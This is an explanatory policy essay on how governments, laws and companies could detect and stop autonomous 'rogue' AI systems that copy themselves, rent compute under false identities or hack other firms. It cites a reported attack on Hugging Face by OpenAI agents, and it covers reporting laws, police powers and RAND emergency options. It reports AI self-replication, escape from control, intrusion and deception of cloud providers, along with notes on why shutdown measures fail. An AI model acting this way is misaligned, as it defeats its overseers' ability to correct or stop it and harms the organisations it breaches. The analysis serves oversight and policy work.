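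Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, said in Gulf News that an AI has no one to turn it off if it rents its own machines or runs on machines whose owners don't know it is there. John Thickstun of Cornell University replied that the smartest models need huge data centres, and that very few places could host one. He said he would worry more if there were evidence that such models could copy themselves. Palisade's experiment in May showed that weaker models already can. Hugging Face also ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate the attack. Thickstun's argument is stronger for the few most powerful models than for those a rogue AI could download.

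If an ownerless AI attacked Hugging Face, the company could repair its servers and replace its credentials just as quickly. To stop the attacker, it would also need to find the computers the AI was using and persuade whoever ran them to switch them off. Hugging Face had an OpenAI server's address in its records, and a similar clue might lead to a cloud provider. But the two companies connected their investigations only after OpenAI had found the stolen credentials on its side, and a provider renting chips to an unknown customer might never investigate.

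Having an owner also hindered the response in some ways. OpenAI's staff let the test run on 27 June because they knew the agents were theirs and thought they understood what was happening. A cloud provider that caught a new customer behaving the same way would probably have closed the account that afternoon. OpenAI also had a reputation to protect, which gave it a reason to say nothing about the wiki. Nobody would have a reason to cover up for an ownerless AI, except perhaps the company whose model it was or a company whose machines it had used.

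Most of the new kill switches would be no use against an AI with no owner. The software company MuleSoft, for example, sells one that blocks the credentials an agent needs, which works when the customer controls both the agent and the credentials. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed a broader mechanism that makes chips stop working unless someone renews their licence. That could stop an AI with no owner if somebody knew which chips it was using. As Axios points out, though, countries would have to agree to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge AI chip, and engineers would first have to make it hard to tamper with.

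## Which laws, reporting duties and emergency plans apply

OpenAI told the public nothing about the German wiki until Reuters reported on it, and it probably broke no AI law by keeping quiet. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require the company that built a model to report certain incidents to a government. This duty usually begins when somebody gets hurt, however much computing the AI uses.

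### What developers have to report

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who has trained a "frontier model", meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) to train. These developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury.
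- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised or escaping its developer's control.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

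Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

The break-in at Hugging Face tested SB 53, California's AI safety law, within the law's first year. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold. This is understandable, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing his broader bill in 2024. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack without needing an incident report.

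New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers much less time. They will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, and amendments in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the act, so the duties could still change.

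The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

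The code requires signatories to assess every covered model for the risk of loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-replication as a possible cause. It also counts a model copying its own weights off the company's servers as a cybersecurity breach, so a signatory might have to report it within five days even if nobody was harmed.

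| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations | Frontier developers, much as in California | Providers of systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| When loss of control counts | When it causes death or injury, or a catastrophe | Much as in California | When it leads to a serious incident or breach |
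| Harm threshold | Death or injury; $1 billion for property damage alone | Much as in California | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### A $5 million AI that hurts nobody

Suppose copies of an open-weight model have no known operator, rent $5 million of compute a year and cause no visible harm. At $2.74 an hour per H100, that pays for about 208 H100s running all year, enough for 26 copies if each needs eight.

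SB 53 would probably not cover the model at all. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this estimate, a model with 122 billion parameters, like the Qwen model in Palisade's experiment, would need about 137 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²⁶ operations. That is several times what developers of open-weight models had typically reported using by 2025. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

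A larger model wouldn't change the result, because nobody has died, been injured or lost $1 billion. The AI may have lied to a cloud provider about who it is, but the law's deception category covers only lies to the developer. The law sets no spending threshold, so an AI that rented $5 billion of compute without hurting anyone still wouldn't trigger a report.

The cloud provider is much more likely than the developer to notice something odd, but SB 53 doesn't require it to report incidents unless it also builds frontier models, and then only incidents involving those models. It could still file a report as a member of the public. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's. The report must also explain why the incident qualifies as critical, and this one doesn't qualify.

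New York's law isn't in force yet, but the result should be the same when it is. IRMI, an insurance publisher, describes a reporting mechanism that is almost identical to California's and that members of the public can also use.

EU law comes closest to applying. The same model would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations with about 14 trillion training tokens, a realistic amount, although many models use only part of their network for each token and so need fewer operations. Releasing the weights openly doesn't exempt a systemic-risk model from the reporting duty. But the provider has to report only serious incidents, and an AI that pays for its servers and harms nobody hasn't caused one. The clause on copying weights doesn't apply either, because anyone can download open weights without breaking in.

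So none of the three laws would require a report. If the 26 copies were of a secret model that had escaped from a leading company, the EU code's five-day deadline would probably apply, and California's category for deceiving the developer might too. In this example, whether a duty exists depends on the model's origin, not on the $5 million.

### What police and courts can do

Authorities can act even if no one is required to report. Scher points out that no law forbids an autonomous AI from existing. This matters most for criminal charges, which require a defendant. The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to "whoever" breaks into a computer, and an AI is not a legal person.

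Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim can sue, and some offences become felonies, once losses reach just $5,000 in a year, about the cost of renting one H100 GPU for 76 days. But an AI that rents its machines hasn't broken into anything, so if it gave a false name, wire fraud is the better fit. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that tricking someone into a contract can be fraud even without intent to cause them a financial loss. A person who knowingly lent the AI a name could therefore face charges even if nobody lost money, but a prosecutor who turns down cases with small losses is unlikely to take that one.

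Seizing the machines is easier because a search warrant covers a place or a thing and doesn't have to name a suspect. Investigators need probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime or property used in one. Whether a program can commit a crime when nobody directs it is untested. Investigators might not have to settle that, since they could rarely rule out a human operator at the start.

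American police can also clean up hijacked computers remotely. Since 2016, Rule 41 of the federal criminal procedure rules has allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches of damaged computers spread across five or more court districts. In January 2025 the FBI used this power to delete a Chinese spying program called PlugX from about 4,258 American computers. No one had to be in custody first. But PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which a rogue AI is unlikely to have.

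These powers are weaker abroad, where police need the other country's help. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, commits its members to help one another preserve and share electronic evidence. But India, one of the four countries in Palisade's chain, has not joined it.

Companies can go to court too, as Microsoft did over the stolen keys to its AI service. A company can sue before it knows who the defendants are, but it has to show that they harmed it. If it wins an order, American firms that run web addresses or servers must obey it, even when the defendants live abroad. Microsoft's seizure of a website would have worked just as well if a program had been running the site. In the $5 million case, however, no company has lost anything, so none can bring such a lawsuit.

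The American government can also sue property directly, in a process called civil forfeiture, as it did in *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins*. It could sue an AI's cryptocurrency this way without a human defendant, but it would have to connect the money to a crime, so an AI that earns its money honestly would again be the hardest to reach.

The cloud provider needs none of this, since a false name is reason enough to close the account.

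### Who has to check the customer

A provider is much more likely to find a false name if the law requires it to check customers' identities. Banks have had to do this for decades. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for cloud companies, but two years later it had not issued a final version.

The rule would have required American providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to collect each customer's name, address and payment details and to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The proposal grew out of concern about foreign hackers, so it focuses on foreign customers. A rogue AI with convincing papers for a Delaware company might pass as a domestic one. The reporting requirement wouldn't cover it either, because the AI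 would be running an existing model, not training one.

The rule could still have made the $5 million operation harder to set up. If the AI split its chips among ten providers, it would have to deceive ten companies instead of one, and if one spotted a forged document, that could help the others detect the fraud. Cloud companies objected to the cost, and they also risked losing customers, who could avoid the checks by renting from a provider in another country. Providers would also learn little from identity checks about what a customer is running, since a real person could open the account with a valid passport and then never check how it was used.

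### Plans for a catastrophe

At the other extreme, RAND, an American research organisation, has studied what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a disaster. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the country might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that could burn out electronics on the ground. A strong pulse reaches only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 detonations. Even that might not work, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse by a factor of ten, and many data centres may be at least that well shielded. The pulses could also wreck the power grid that people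 would need to survive and fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

The second option is to shut down the internet. The United States might try to take over the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, when the copies stored elsewhere expired, but an AI could get around this by saving the numerical addresses. The United States could also try to make the main network companies stop announcing routes for traffic, but many of them are outside the country.

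Cutting the physical connections would be slower. The world has more than 1,500 internet exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Doing so would also disrupt payments, hospitals and emergency services, and the AI would still be on every machine it had already reached.

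Finally, the government could release narrow AI programs to fight the rogue AI. Some would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, while others would find its copies and delete them. These programs don't exist yet, and people could lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable and that preventing the scenario matters most. The options make sense only if the AI would do more damage than they would. Stopping the $5 million AI would require one of the local measures that the study deliberately leaves out, such as cutting power to a data centre. Even that would be excessive for an AI running on 208 rented chips if the provider could close the account.

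In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) tries to set out the possible responses between closing an account and setting off a nuclear weapon. For an AI that is deliberately resisting control, the lowest of three classes of response includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and sending other AIs after it. The middle class includes shutting down networks and denying the AI compute, with several countries acting together. The highest includes turning off power and factories, even if that causes catastrophic damage, to avoid something worse.

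The framework separates containing an AI from getting rid of it. If a government reconnects its networks while dormant copies remain on a few devices, the AI can start spreading again. Defenders had the same problem with the Conficker worm, which, unlike an AI, could not plan.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, and argues that extreme incidents may be easier to spot than milder ones. This is reasonable for an AI that attacks a power grid, but a quiet AI would not trigger even the lowest class of response, because no one would have confirmed an incident. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting model weights more securely, which would help prevent an escape from a leading company but not the misbehaviour of a model anyone can download.

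### Officials in a simulated crisis

RAND has also run exercises to rehearse a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, held from the spring of 2025, in which 50 people played the senior officials who advise the president in a national security crisis. Seventeen of the participants were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts.

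In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had launched the attack. By then the agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

The players first had to decide whom to blame. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including steps to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They didn't think the country could do both. A government that mistook a rogue AI for a foreign attack would certainly respond, but it might spend the first week threatening the country whose help it needed most.

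Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They favoured strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In all four exercises they wanted to shut down systems that might be infected. But they didn't know which systems to choose or whether the government could shut them down, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

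They wanted a plan written before the crisis and a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, probably with help from AI companies. Some also wanted to understand the AI's motives so they could try to communicate with it.

The exercises are decent evidence that officials would try to stop a rogue AI that had killed people. They can't show whether officials would try to stop one that hadn't, because the first thing the players heard about was 26 deaths. The organisers also invited people already interested in AI or national security and gave them two hours with no other work. A real official would have other work and might first hear of the $5 million AI as one of many items in a briefing.

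### Is the ability to restrain AI shrinking?

Officials may also have fewer options the longer they wait. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI before they decide to use it. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Matthew Barnett who would bring AIs into the legal system.)

The argument is that governments can restrain AI most easily by limiting training. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, which are hard to hide, but a few GPUs can run the finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor far more machines, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

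Several trends make even training harder to control. Smuggling and ordinary sales spread chips to more places, and researchers are learning to train models across many small sites. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold.

Those rates also affect which models the reporting laws cover. At the slower rate, in about two years a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train could be trained with only 10²⁵. At the faster rate, that drop would take about seven months. California's fixed threshold would then no longer cover some models it was meant to cover. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

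Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose control and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of an AI capable of autonomous replication and adaptation. Ngo argued that a world able to pause AI could also throttle rogue AIs. If Barnett is right, a government that waits until such an AI is loose may no longer be able to pause AI or throttle rogue AIs.

The argument is weaker for the small operations at issue in much of the dispute between Ngo and Segerie. Barnett is concerned with AI that could cause a catastrophe or help build something that could, and accepts that some self-copying AIs might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. The paper cites Vermeer's study to show how hard a dangerous one would be to stop, but that study left out the ordinary local measures. Most AI computing also still takes place in a fairly small number of large data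 centres, which somebody can switch off.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. Someone less worried could conclude instead that governments should not accept definite burdens now to avoid a point of no return that nobody can locate. The case for acting early is stronger for steps that require little money or effort, such as recording where new chips go.

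### The powers people proposed in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential data. This closely matches what happened at Hugging Face. The requirement would not cover an open-weight model that someone had already downloaded.

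In September, Wiener and two fellow lawmakers from New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, with outsiders checking that they kept to it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that the pact would not replace government action, but that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. But a company can leave a voluntary pact when a competitor gets ahead. Illinois is the first state to require outside safety audits by law.

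In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California should make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. They also warn that, because AI changes so quickly, an early law may lock in policies that don't work, so they propose using laws like SB 53 to collect evidence first. But a law with a threshold of death or $1 billion collects very little evidence about near misses, and the state received no mandatory report on the best-documented near miss so far.

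Another objection is that a single federal law should replace the different state laws, as the Trump administration wants. New York's 72-hour deadline is one more difference for companies to track. A federal law could also reach further than a state one, particularly over cloud companies and chip exports. But until Congress passes one, giving up the state laws would leave even fewer duties in place.

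Barnett proposes tracking the chips themselves. New chips would work only if they reported their location, and governments would steer small buyers towards renting from large data centres. This would make a rogue AI easier to stop, because it would nearly always be running on rented chips, and the operator could cut it off. It would also give a few big cloud companies more power over everyone else, and a mechanism that can disable a chip would attract hackers. Players in two of RAND's exercises had similar worries about security and civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into robots and other connected machines.

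Apart from chip tracking, these proposals target AI developers. To cover the $5 million case, a law would have to place a duty on cloud providers, such as telling an authority when they suspect that no person is behind an account. Providers would need a way to detect such accounts without reading their customers' data, and an innocent start-up run by one person and many AI agents could look much the same. A periodic check that an identifiable person still answers for the account would be less intrusive. It would not stop an AI that has a willing human helper, but it would give the police a person to question.
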